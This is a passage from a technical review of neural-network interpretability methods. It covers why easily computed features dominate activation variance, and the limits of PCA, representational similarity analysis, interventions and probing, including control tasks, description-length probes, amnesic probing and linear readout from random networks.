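The network may represent the easy feature more strongly because it learns that feature first. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on parity alone until it had mastered it, then added the copied value, which is the easy feature. Parity accounted for more variance at first, but the copied value overtook it soon after training on it began. The copied value still accounted for more variance at the end, though by a smaller margin than when the network was trained on both from the start. Training the easy feature first changed little, since the network learns it first anyway.

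Training order therefore explains part of the gap. Two networks with the same outputs can also have different activations because of their training histories. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a language model's activations linearly encode how recently it encountered some material in training, and that differences in activation statistics or in the model's confidence do not explain this.

Comparing several networks will not reveal the effect if they all learn in the same order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) proposes that language models acquire skills in a similar order. It counts a skill as acquired at the first training step where performance passes a threshold, and predicts that the resulting orders will agree across models more than expected by chance.

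### How training builds strong and consistent directions

One reason why an early start could have a lasting effect comes from a theory of linear networks by Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?* They consider objects that vary in two yes-or-no properties, such as shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). The activations of a hidden layer can vary with shape, with colour, and with the XOR of the two, which separates red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles. If λ is the strength of one of these patterns in the hidden layer, then during training

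dλ/dt = 2γλab / (1 + γλ)²

where a is the pattern's strength in the input, b is its strength in the target outputs, and γ is a constant that depends on the regularisation. While λ is small, it grows in proportion to its own size, and it grows faster if the pattern is already prominent in the input. Later the denominator slows it down. After long training, the ratio between two patterns approaches

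λ₁/λ₂ = √((a₁/a₂)(b₁/b₂))

If two features matter equally for the output but one is nine times as strong in the input, the stronger one ends up three times as strong in the hidden layer. The imbalance can be much greater during training. With small initial weights, the stronger feature grows large before the weaker one has grown much, and Yang and colleagues prove that smaller initial weights prolong this phase. Consistent with this, Lampinen and colleagues found in experiments that smaller initial weights led to somewhat larger gaps between easy and hard features.

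Theory and experiment differ on the effect of depth. The equations imply that adding hidden layers to a linear network moves the ratio in the last layer closer to the ratio in the targets. The gap between two features with equal weight in the targets should therefore shrink with depth, but Lampinen and colleagues found larger gaps in deeper networks. A likely reason is that the theory covers only patterns already linearly present in the input. The parity of four separate values is not linearly present, so the network has to construct it with nonlinear units. The theoretical solution also assumes that the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer.

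Yang and colleagues developed the theory mainly to find out when a concept has the same direction in different contexts. They take the direction from the average red circle to the average red square, and the corresponding direction for blue objects, and define α as the cosine of the angle between them. When α is 1, the two directions coincide and shape has a linear representation in the formal sense. For data with the symmetry they assume,

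α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

where ν is the strength of the XOR pattern divided by the strength of shape. Whatever the network encodes about the combination of shape and colour thus makes the direction of shape less consistent.

The consistency affects how well a probe works on objects unlike those it was trained on. Suppose a probe learns to tell squares from circles using only red objects. If the projected activations are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, its error rate on blue objects is about Φ(−αd/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and d is the distance between the averages for blue squares and blue circles. When d/2σ = 2, the error rate is about 2% for α = 1 and 25% for α = 1/3.

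After long training, α follows from the ratio given above. If XOR and shape are equally strong in the input (ν = 1) and XOR is a quarter as strong as shape in the targets (ν = 1/4), then ν is 1/2 in a single hidden layer and α is 1/3. With eight hidden layers, α in the last one rises to about 0.55, close to the targets' own value of 0.6. When the targets contain no XOR pattern, as with separate labels for shape and colour, α reaches 1 in a linear network regardless of the input. It may not reach 1 in a ReLU network, because the input's geometry has more influence.

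Yang and colleagues also show that, for very wide networks, applying a ReLU or a similar smooth function never moves α further from zero and usually moves it closer. This suggests that skipping the nonlinear step just before the measurement might make a concept's direction more consistent. They tested this on Google's language model Gemma 4 E2B, using 18 bilingual concepts such as English and Spanish, each with 80 word pairs like "man" and "hombre". Replacing the nonlinear function in the preceding feed-forward block with the identity increased α for all 18 concepts. Probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of them, and accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average. α therefore changed in the direction the theory predicts, but the benefit to probes was small.

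### Many ways to encode a nonlinear feature

Besides learning order, Lampinen and colleagues suspected that hard features look weak because a network can compute them in several ways that are not equivalent. XOR shows how. One network might use a unit for "x or y" and a unit for "x and y", and subtract the second from the first. Another might use a unit for "x but not y" and a unit for "y but not x", and add them:

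| Input (x, y) | XOR | Or-unit, and-unit | x-only unit, y-only unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

A linear probe reads XOR perfectly from either pair of units, but XOR explains only a third of the variance in each network. The rest distinguishes (0, 0) from (1, 1) in the network with the or-unit, and (1, 0) from (0, 1) in the other. Each network discards a distinction that the other keeps, so no function could convert the activations of one into those of the other. Linear features don't have such alternatives. If a unit copies x, all of its variance comes from x, and other natural ways of representing x differ only by a linear transformation.

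To count everything that might contribute to the parity, Lampinen and colleagues replaced the parity's value in the regression with a label for the exact pattern of its four inputs. Any function of those inputs, including every intermediate step that involves only them, is a weighted sum of the 16 possible labels. In the XOR example, the corresponding regression from all four input patterns explains 100% of the variance in both networks.

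With this more generous measure, the gap was still large when the network learned the two features together, but it disappeared when the network learned the parity first. In some of those cases, the parity's inputs explained slightly more variance than the copied value. Neither cause was enough to explain the gap on its own, but together they accounted for it.

However, the generous measure also counts any variation caused by the four inputs individually, whether or not the network uses that variation to compute the parity. Before any training, the 16 input patterns already explained more variance than the copied value did. The result therefore shows that information from the four inputs accounts for as much of the layer's variance as the copied value, not that the parity itself does.

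### Frequency, position and number of values

Properties other than complexity, such as how common a feature is, also affected how strongly networks represented it. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to compute two copied values and two parities. One feature of each kind equaled 1 in half of the inputs, and the other in only 10%. The networks computed all four perfectly, but the rare features explained less variance than common ones of the same kind. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features receive more updates during training and are learned earlier.

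Rare features also explain less variance because they are rare. The variance a feature explains is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the time it is present. If two features shift the activation by the same distance, one present 10% of the time explains only 36% as much variance as one present half the time (0.09 versus 0.25). A rare feature's low share of the variance therefore does not show that the network represents it weakly when it is present.

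In transformers, how much variance a feature explained also depended on the order of the outputs. Lampinen and colleagues used transformers with an encoder, which processes the whole input, and a decoder, which produces the answers one at a time. The input was a string of 40 letters, and the answers were eight facts about separate stretches of it, such as whether a stretch matched a particular sequence exactly or whether the number of matching letters was odd. They trained models on 128 such tasks with the answers in random order. In the decoder's last layer, simpler features generally explained more variance, and so did features whose answers came earlier. The position of the answer had little effect in the encoder.

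Another experiment used English sentences from a small grammar. Near the output, the identities of the nouns in particular roles, which have many possible values, explained the most variance. Whether a noun was singular or plural explained much less. The sentence's emotional tone, with three possible values, explained more than its tense, with two. Each possible value adds another output for the network to separate from the rest. Identifying the subject requires parsing the sentence, so a feature can be strong near the output without being simple.

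### When the bias disappears or reverses

The clearest exception came from images. Lampinen and colleagues generated pictures of single objects, each with one of ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes, and trained image classifiers to report all three. Colour is the easiest, since a single pixel of the object can reveal it, and shape took the networks longest to learn. Colour explained the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, as expected, but shape explained the most in ResNets, even though they also learned colour first. Colour dominated in ResNets only briefly before shape overtook it, so being learned first doesn't guarantee a feature a lasting advantage.

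Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the connections that carry each block's input forward unchanged may favour features spread over a large area, such as shape. Networks with similar connections still favoured the copied value over the parity, so these connections do not reverse the bias everywhere. Reducing the ten classes to two weakened the ResNets' preference for shape, and adding two irrelevant objects to the picture turned it into a preference for colour and texture. When both kinds of network had to report relations between objects, such as whether two had the same colour, these relations explained less variance than the properties of a single object. Most of the difference had faded by the last hidden layer.

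Transformer encoders are another exception. One task used strings of 20 types of brackets, nested up to ten levels deep. In the decoder, the type of the first bracket explained the most variance, and it can be read without knowing the string's structure. In the encoder, the most variance was explained by the maximum nesting depth, which depends on the whole string. A structural feature also dominated the encoder for the English sentences, namely whether the clauses were nested or followed one another. A researcher could thus reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on whether they measured its encoder or its decoder.

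The third exception depends on the optimiser, which is the rule that turns errors into weight changes, and on dropout, which switches off random units during training. The basic optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Adam, which is more common in practice, adjusts the step size for each weight. When Lampinen and colleagues changed only the optimiser, every one they tried produced a large gap in favour of the copied value. When they added dropout, the gap remained with SGD, but with Adam and a moderate amount of dropout, the parity explained slightly more variance than the copied value.

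*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) describes a related difference between the optimisers. Networks trained on clusters of points with gradient descent learned a linear boundary, while those trained with Adam learned a nonlinear one that was closer to the best possible. But that result concerns which solution a network learns, and Adam without dropout did not remove the gap between the two features. The reversal also appeared only at the very end of training. When the networks already answered 90–95% of the parity questions correctly, the copied value still dominated under every optimiser. In transformers trained on the letter strings, dropout did not reverse the bias even at the end. Lampinen and colleagues therefore expect large models, which usually stop training well before they have learned all they can, to resemble the earlier stages, but they did not test this.

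### What principal components leave out

Many methods for simplifying activations keep the parts with the most variance. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. In the example with units at ±3 and ±1, the first component contains only A, so a plot of that component would not show B.

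Lampinen and colleagues had the network compute its outputs from only the top components of its last hidden layer. Two components were enough for it to copy the value perfectly, but its answers about the parity were no better than guessing with fewer than four. Removing the top components instead harmed the copied value first. In a separate set of plots, the parity first became visible in the third component when the network had one easy feature to learn, and in the sixth when it had four. A plot of two or three components could therefore miss a feature that entirely determines one of the network's outputs.

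The same kind of loss occurs in language models. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, projected the activations of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, onto eight components at several layers. These components kept about 95% of the variance, but the model's perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 47 means the model is as uncertain as it would be with 47 equally likely next tokens. With 256 components, which kept 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was still 145.

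*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single component accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models, and for 97% in GPT-2. The cause is a few extremely large values that appear at a few token positions, depend little on the text, and attract attention to those positions. The dominant direction is therefore largely a by-product of how the model allocates attention, rather than a simple feature of the text that the model represents strongly. For this reason, we can't conclude that the missing variance in GPT-2 consists of complex features.

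These values make percentages of total variance almost useless for comparing features. If the first component holds 99.9% of the variance, a feature that explains 30% of the rest explains only 0.03% of the total. A model that reconstructs activations can also score very well while missing a lot. Delisle and Tan trained one on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the first component. Leaving out the first token of each text reduces the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share in Qwen-2.5-7B is still 99.7%.

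### Networks that look similar and compute different things

Researchers often use representational similarity analysis to compare a network with another network or with a brain. For each system, they measure the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs. They then correlate the two lists of distances. The method doesn't require the systems to have matching units, but features with high variance contribute most to the distances.

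Lampinen and colleagues compared the representations of networks trained on easy features, hard features or both. Networks that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to those that computed only the easy one and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard features did not look particularly similar to each other, and in some cases they looked more similar to networks that computed only easy features from the same inputs. Measuring similarity by angle instead of distance gave much the same results.

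The two encodings of XOR in the table show how this can happen. Both networks compute XOR perfectly, but when we measure the six distances between the four inputs in each network, the two sets of distances have a correlation of −0.79. For two networks that each use a single unit to copy x, the correlation would be 1.

The problem goes beyond particular features. Braun and colleagues prove that a linear network with enough hidden units can compute the same function with a wide variety of hidden activations. In one task, a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, and one solution with no errors has hidden activations that form the outline of an elephant. They also reshaped the activations of a ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits, so that its activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted class for any image in the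 training set.

They then asked what would force a network to reflect the structure of its task. Good performance on new data does not, nor does robustness to noise in the input. Robustness to noise in the weights does. Take a single hidden unit with h = w₁x and y = w₂h, where x is 1 or −1 and the correct output is y = x, so w₁w₂ = 1. If both weights have independent random errors with variance σ², the expected squared error of the output is

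σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴

Without the tiny last term, this is 2σ² when both weights are 1 and about 9.1σ² when they are 3 and 1/3. Noise in the weights therefore favours a particular scale for the activations. In larger linear networks, it also fixes the similarities between inputs, so the activations can vary only by rotation or reflection.

This proof establishes which solutions exist but doesn't show which ones training finds. Training from small initial weights tends to produce activations that reflect the task, as it did in the digit network before Braun and colleagues reshaped its activations. The experiments of Lampinen and colleagues are a more direct warning for practice because their networks came from ordinary training and still gave misleading comparisons.

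In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues describe another consequence, this one for neuroscience. Researchers often treat how accurately one person's brain activity predicts another's as an upper limit for any model, and the remainder as noise. But networks trained on several hard features matched networks trained on several easy ones better than they matched each other. By that standard, a model that could not solve the hard tasks would have reached the limit, and some of the supposed noise would have been the solution to those tasks.

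### Why interventions do not settle the matter

All these measurements are correlations, so the parity's 5% could have been an incidental trace that the network did not use. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the activations predicted with and without each feature, then added multiples of this difference to the network's activations or subtracted them. Changing the activations along the copied value's difference reversed the network's answer about that value on every test input and changed no answers about the parity. Changing them along the parity's difference reversed only the answers about the parity, unless the change was extremely large.

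Reversing the parity took a smaller change than changing the other feature because the parity has lower variance. Similarly, in the earlier example, B needs a shift of 2 to go from one value to the other, while A needs a shift of 6. The network depends on both features for its answers, but an accidental disturbance of a given size is more likely to affect the parity.

Relying on interventions does not avoid the problem, because an intervention can confirm that a feature affects the output but cannot reveal a feature that nobody thought to test. In this experiment, Lampinen and colleagues already knew which two features to test. In an unfamiliar network, researchers usually choose their targets by looking at principal components, regressions or clusters, which favour features with high variance. Shi and colleagues discuss choosing directions by how sensitive the model's output is to them instead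 of by how much they vary.

Strong interventions can also hide other causes. Suppose a network answers "yes" when u + v is positive, where u is −3, 0 or 3 and v is −1 or 1. Setting u to 3 or −3 determines the answer on every input, which makes u look like the only cause even though v alone determines the answer whenever u is naturally 0. Lampinen and colleagues call this preemption, and it is most likely to mislead when the tested feature is much stronger than the others.

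They worry that the field may suffer from a "streetlight effect", like someone who looks for lost keys only where the light is good. Researchers would keep finding strongly represented features, which may also be the easiest to interpret, and would overlook weakly represented ones that matter just as much for behaviour. This concern does not settle whether sparse autoencoders have the same problem.

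One could object that none of this is a bias, because easy and hard features really do require different computations and their strengths have real effects. Lampinen and colleagues found some evidence of such effects when they trained new classifiers on the activations of their finished networks, using a label that the copied value and the parity predicted equally well. When both features were reliable predictors, the classifiers relied much more on the copied value, so a strongly represented feature can have more influence on later learning. They sympathize with the objection but reply that they are concerned with the conclusions researchers draw. Whether or not the difference in strength is called a bias, it is a mistake to infer from it that the parity matters less to the network that was trained to compute it.

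The researchers still think studying activations is worthwhile, since the features it finds most easily do affect behaviour. However, it becomes harder to show that an explanation is complete. They recommend describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible and checking which parts of it the known features account for. In the small network, this check would quickly reveal that a feature was missing, because the copied value doesn't account for any of the second output. Nobody has a complete list of behaviours to check against for a language model or a brain. The correction that closed the gap in the small network can't be used there either, because it required training the hard feature first and knowing exactly which inputs it depends on.

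## What does a successful probe prove?

Researchers have drawn three conclusions from accurate probes: that a feature is present in the activations, that the network uses it, and that it is one of the main axes along which the activations vary. Activations can contain a feature that the network never uses, and a network can use a feature that accounts for little of the variation, as the parity network of Lampinen and colleagues did.

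To show that a feature is present in the activations, a researcher has to rule out that the probe computed the feature itself or relied on something correlated with it. To show that the network uses the feature, the researcher has to change the activations and see what happens to the output. To show that the feature is one of the main axes of the activations, the researcher has to measure how well the feature predicts the activations, rather than how well the activations predict the feature.

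### Information that a network carries and does not use

Suppose one unit in a layer copies the input x, and the next layer multiplies that unit by zero. A probe can read x perfectly from that unit, but the unit has no effect on the output.

Belinkov and Glass's survey describes a less artificial case. Vanmassenhove and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on the sentence encodings of a translation network. The classifier predicted tense correctly about 90% of the time, but the network's translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time. If both figures apply to the same sentences, the classifier was right and the translation was wrong in at least 11% of them. Vanmassenhove and colleagues concluded that the network loses some of the information while producing the translation. The survey also includes Cífka and Bojar (2018), who compared several translation systems and found that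 those with better probe scores tended to translate worse.

Most of the probing work that Belinkov and Glass reviewed measures correlation, but they single out one study that went further. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) examined how a recurrent language model chooses between singular and plural verbs when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "the author of the books writes". They trained probes to predict the verb's number from the activations. Using the upper layer's hidden activations, the probes were right on average 90% of the time when the model preferred the correct verb and 62% of the time when it preferred the wrong one.

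They then paused the model just after the subject and nudged its activations so that the probe's prediction moved towards the correct answer. For a logistic probe, such a step has the form

h → h + η(t − p)w

where t is the correct answer (0 or 1), p is the probe's probability for 1, w holds the probe's weights, and η sets the size of the step. The model then processed the rest of the sentence from the altered activations. Its accuracy in choosing the verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. Belinkov and Glass object that the study did not report the effect on the model's overall quality. It does mention a comparison of perplexity on a small set of sentences, which found no strong differences.

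The model's choice of verb therefore depends at least partly on the information the probe reads. The result doesn't show that the model could have corrected its own mistakes, because the researchers supplied the right answer. Giulianelli and colleagues also found that a probe trained on activations at the subject worked poorly at later words, although probes trained at those words did well. The model stored the same information differently as the sentence went on, so a probe that fails at one position may be reading the wrong direction in the activations.

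### Weak probes and strong probes

Even the claim that a feature is present depends on the choice of probe. A linear probe may miss a complex feature that the network stores nonlinearly. A more powerful probe may compute the feature itself rather than read it from the network. For example, a probe with a hidden layer can compute the XOR of x and y when the network has stored only x and y.

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the ten sentence-level probing tasks that researchers later used to compare the layers of BERT. Each task has 100,000 training sentences, enough to train probes with several layers in case a property is encoded nonlinearly. According to Belinkov and Glass, deeper probes generally raise scores without changing which network or component scores highest. In the 2018 study, however, deeper probes helped most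 on tasks that require subtler linguistic knowledge, such as judging the depth of a sentence's parse tree or detecting that two clauses have been swapped, as in "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories".

Such a gain may occur because the network encodes these properties nonlinearly, or because the deeper probe is computing more of the answer itself. The choice of probe therefore matters most for the features that people expect to be hard to read. The measured difference between simple and complex features will tend to be too large with linear probes and too small with powerful ones.

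### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe gives each word in a text one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word from its activation and remember the tag, which it can do only for words in its training data. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

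They tested probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do the real task equally well, but the largest can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. It also made different mistakes, such as tagging "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun when the annotators had chosen the singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them, which a linear probe is less able to do.

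Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). On an untrained network that received the same word vectors, the probe reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of only 20.6. A word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech and is easier to read near the input. The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may therefore reflect easier access to word identity, and the same problem could affect any ranking of layers by accuracy alone.

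The method doesn't remove the dilemma for harder tasks. When the probe had to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, the simplest probe scored 89.0% and one with two hidden layers scored 93.9%. After both were tuned for selectivity, they scored 91.0% and 92.8%, and the larger probe was still less selective. Hewitt and Liang infer that the simple probe can't extract some information about syntax, and accept that researchers may need a stronger one in such cases.

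Others have criticised the control task itself. The objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* concerns words like "love", which can be a noun or a verb.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word in the control task has the same random tag everywhere, so the best solver is a memoriser that ignores context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a prompt-based probe that reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper supported the opposite conclusion. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone.

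High selectivity rules out only the memorisation of words, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far in treating it as a sign that the representation encodes the feature. A probe can also rely on a correlated feature. In 95.2% of Conneau and colleagues' test sentences, the tense of the main verb was also the most common tense in the sentence. A probe that detected only the most common tense would therefore seem to detect the main verb's tense very accurately.

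### Counting the effort of the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the labels. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels. If they share a trained probe, an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for each label, where p is the probability the probe assigns to that label. Confident, correct predictions therefore take almost no bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to communicate it.

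One method charges for the probe's weights directly. The other, called online coding, charges for the examples that the probe needs in order to learn. Alice sends a small first block of labels without any predictions. Both sides train the same probe on that block, Alice uses it to encode the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. With K possible labels, the total cost is

t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

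where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next one.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels to encode. A probe trained on one set of activations predicts perfectly after 10 examples, while a probe trained on another needs 500. Until a probe predicts perfectly, each label takes about one bit to encode, so the description lengths are about 10 bits and 500 bits, even though both probes end up with perfect accuracy. Usable information, as Xu and colleagues define it, depends on how well the best allowed probe predicts, while description length also depends on how hard that probe is to find.

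Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with a large probe with two hidden layers. On the word vectors below ELMo's contextual layers, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send with online coding and the real ones took 173. On the first contextual layer, the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones took 96. Across ten probe settings, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random task in eight, but the random task never had the shorter description length.

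The coding method that counts the probe's weights toward the description length also removes neurons the probe doesn't need. On the first contextual layer, it kept 55 and 35 neurons in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Description length also distinguished trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy did. For parts of speech, a probe on the first layer was 97.8% accurate with the trained network and 95.7% with random weights, but online coding took 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the untrained one. Across seven tasks, the trained network had the shorter code except on coreference at the second layer, where one of the two coding methods gave the untrained network a slightly shorter code.

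This eases the dilemma because researchers can use a strong probe and still measure how much it has to learn. But a short code doesn't show that the network fully computed the feature. A probe can learn the XOR of two clean units from few examples and with few neurons, so it may have done the last step itself. A short code also doesn't show that the network uses the feature.

### Removing the information

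Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by deleting a feature from the activations and measuring the damage. They first trained a linear probe for the feature, then removed the part of every activation that lies along the probe's weights:

h → h − (w · h / ‖w‖²)w

After this step, w · h is zero for every input, so the probe always gives the same answer. A new probe may still find the feature along another direction, so the researchers repeated both steps until a new probe did barely better than always choosing the most common label.

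They removed six features from the last layer of the 12-layer BERT, then checked how often the model still predicted the right word. In the first experiment the word was visible in the input, and the intact model was right 94% of the time. As a control, they removed equally many random directions:

| Feature | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the feature | Word accuracy without random directions |
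|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing this information did not reduce the model's accuracy. Removing the coarse part of speech did far more damage than the random control. A second control restored the model's accuracy by giving back the correct part-of-speech labels and training the model to use them. Across the six features, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage was close to zero, although six is a small sample.

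The evidence about grammatical relations is weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest. The BERT layer has 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them destroys nearly all its information, and removing random directions was almost as harmful. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.67%. The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the setting. With the word hidden, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions, and removing them from the middle layers had a larger effect. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and only carry them to the end.

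A feature can matter most at a different depth from the one where it becomes readable. Tenney and colleagues found that parts of speech become readable early in BERT. But Elazar and colleagues found that, when the input word was not masked, removing part-of-speech information at layer 11 reduced word-prediction accuracy the most, by 41 points.

After a feature is linearly removed from one layer, later layers may still be able to compute it. When Elazar and colleagues removed the coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points, so the network had largely rebuilt it. They also assume that a network cannot use information that a probe predicts no better than chance. This assumption fails for linear probes. If a layer holds x and y but not their product xy, it has no linear trace of XOR to remove, and the next layer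 can still compute it. The method is therefore least conclusive for complex features. The deleted directions may also carry correlated features, so a drop in accuracy is hard to attribute to the removed feature alone.

### Linear readout from random features

A feature that passes all these tests may still be a minor part of the representation. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can succeed even on a network with random weights if the network is wide enough. They consider latent variables, the quantities behind the data, such as an object's position in a drawn scene.

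Suppose every unit computes a random nonlinear function of the input. For a sufficiently smooth latent variable z, there is a way to weight all the possible random functions so that their weighted average equals z. A network with d units contains a random sample of those functions, and a linear probe can compute the weighted average over the sample. As in an opinion poll, a larger sample comes closer to the true average. The expected squared error of this probe is at most

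K²R² / d

where K is a limit on the size of each function's output and R measures how complicated z is relative to the random functions. A variable with twice the R needs four times as many units for the same guarantee. Random features therefore make simple variables readable first.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three diagnostics to distinguish two kinds of representation that a linear probe cannot tell apart. In what they call a linear world model, the activations are mostly a linear function of the latent variables. In a kernel machine, a linear probe can still read the same variables, but they lie inside a much larger, curved structure.

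Reverse predictivity is the share of variance in the activations that all the latent variables together explain. If two units encode two latent variables and 198 other units vary just as much for unrelated reasons, a probe can read both variables perfectly, but reverse predictivity is only 1%. In a linear fit, r latent variables can explain at most as much variance as the r largest principal components.

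Spectral concentration measures whether the latent variables account for those largest components. It rescales the top r components to equal variance and averages the share of each that is a linear function of those variables. The remaining diagnostic, generalisation, tests whether a probe trained under one condition works under another, such as on pictures in a different style. High scores do not prove that there is a linear world model, although low scores are evidence against one.

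The first test of the diagnostics was a simulation with two latent variables. A fixed set of 256 random cosine functions transformed the variables, and a ReLU network processed the result. A linear probe could read both variables almost perfectly from an untrained network with random weights once it had about 100 units per layer. At 1,024 units, the probe's R² was 1.000 for both trained and untrained networks. Reverse predictivity, however, was about 0.2 without training, 0.78 after training, and 0.99 after training with weight decay, which penalises large weights. Reading a variable from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so the penalty favours directions with more variance. Spectral concentration distinguished trained from untrained networks less clearly at this width, because the untrained network reached 0.71.

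Pretrained image models fell in between. In the main test, probes predicted the 12 position coordinates of four people and two animals in drawings made in two styles. On DINOv3-B/16, a model trained without labels, the average R² was 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. Better-tuned probes narrowed the gap, reaching 0.91 on the trained model and 0.66 on the random one. Reverse predictivity was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random one. In one of the styles, for which the ceiling was calculated separately, the trained model reached 35% of it and the random one 5%. The random network did better on the people than on the animals, which are smaller and presumably take more computation to locate.

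When the probes were tested on the other style, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one. These figures come from activations averaged over the image. Training made little difference in this test for CLIP, which learned from images with captions. It scored 0.34 across styles, and its random version scored 0.31. Within the DINOv3 family, positions were more readable from the largest model than from the smallest (0.914 against 0.855), but they accounted for less of the largest model's variance (0.169 against 0.257).

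Results were similar for photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, where trained models reached 28–36% of the ceiling and random ones reached 7–11%. On very simple pictures, such as drawings of single shapes, a random network could score higher than a trained one. Reverse predictivity on those drawings was 0.61 for the random DINOv3 and 0.09 for the trained one. Position and size account for much of the variation in such pictures, so a random network whose activations stay close to its input scores well without having learned anything.

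A score can also be low because a network encodes a variable faithfully but along a curve, as Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a layer has two units, cos θ and sin θ, that encode only the angle θ. If θ is uniform between −π and π, a linear regression from θ explains only 3/π², or about 30%, of the variance in the units. If the researcher describes the angle by its sine and cosine instead, the score is 100%. In two of six comparisons between a trained and a random network on standard benchmarks, which network scored higher depended on how the researchers coded the factors. Reverse predictivity also gives little weight to features that are rare, low in variance or in superposition, so it cannot show that a feature is unimportant.

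### Why abstract labels are harder to check

A text search can verify that a sentence contains the word "cake", but an abstract label depends on somebody's definition. In ordinary text, abstract concepts also usually come with surface clues that a probe could use instead of the concept itself.

The control task of Hewitt and Liang doesn't transfer easily to such labels. It works because words recur, so a probe can memorise their random labels in training and be tested on the same words. Whole sentences rarely recur, so if each had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new sentences, and every probe would look selective. A useful control has to target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will produce a successful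 result when the researchers insert it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the paper's main analysis beat this control.

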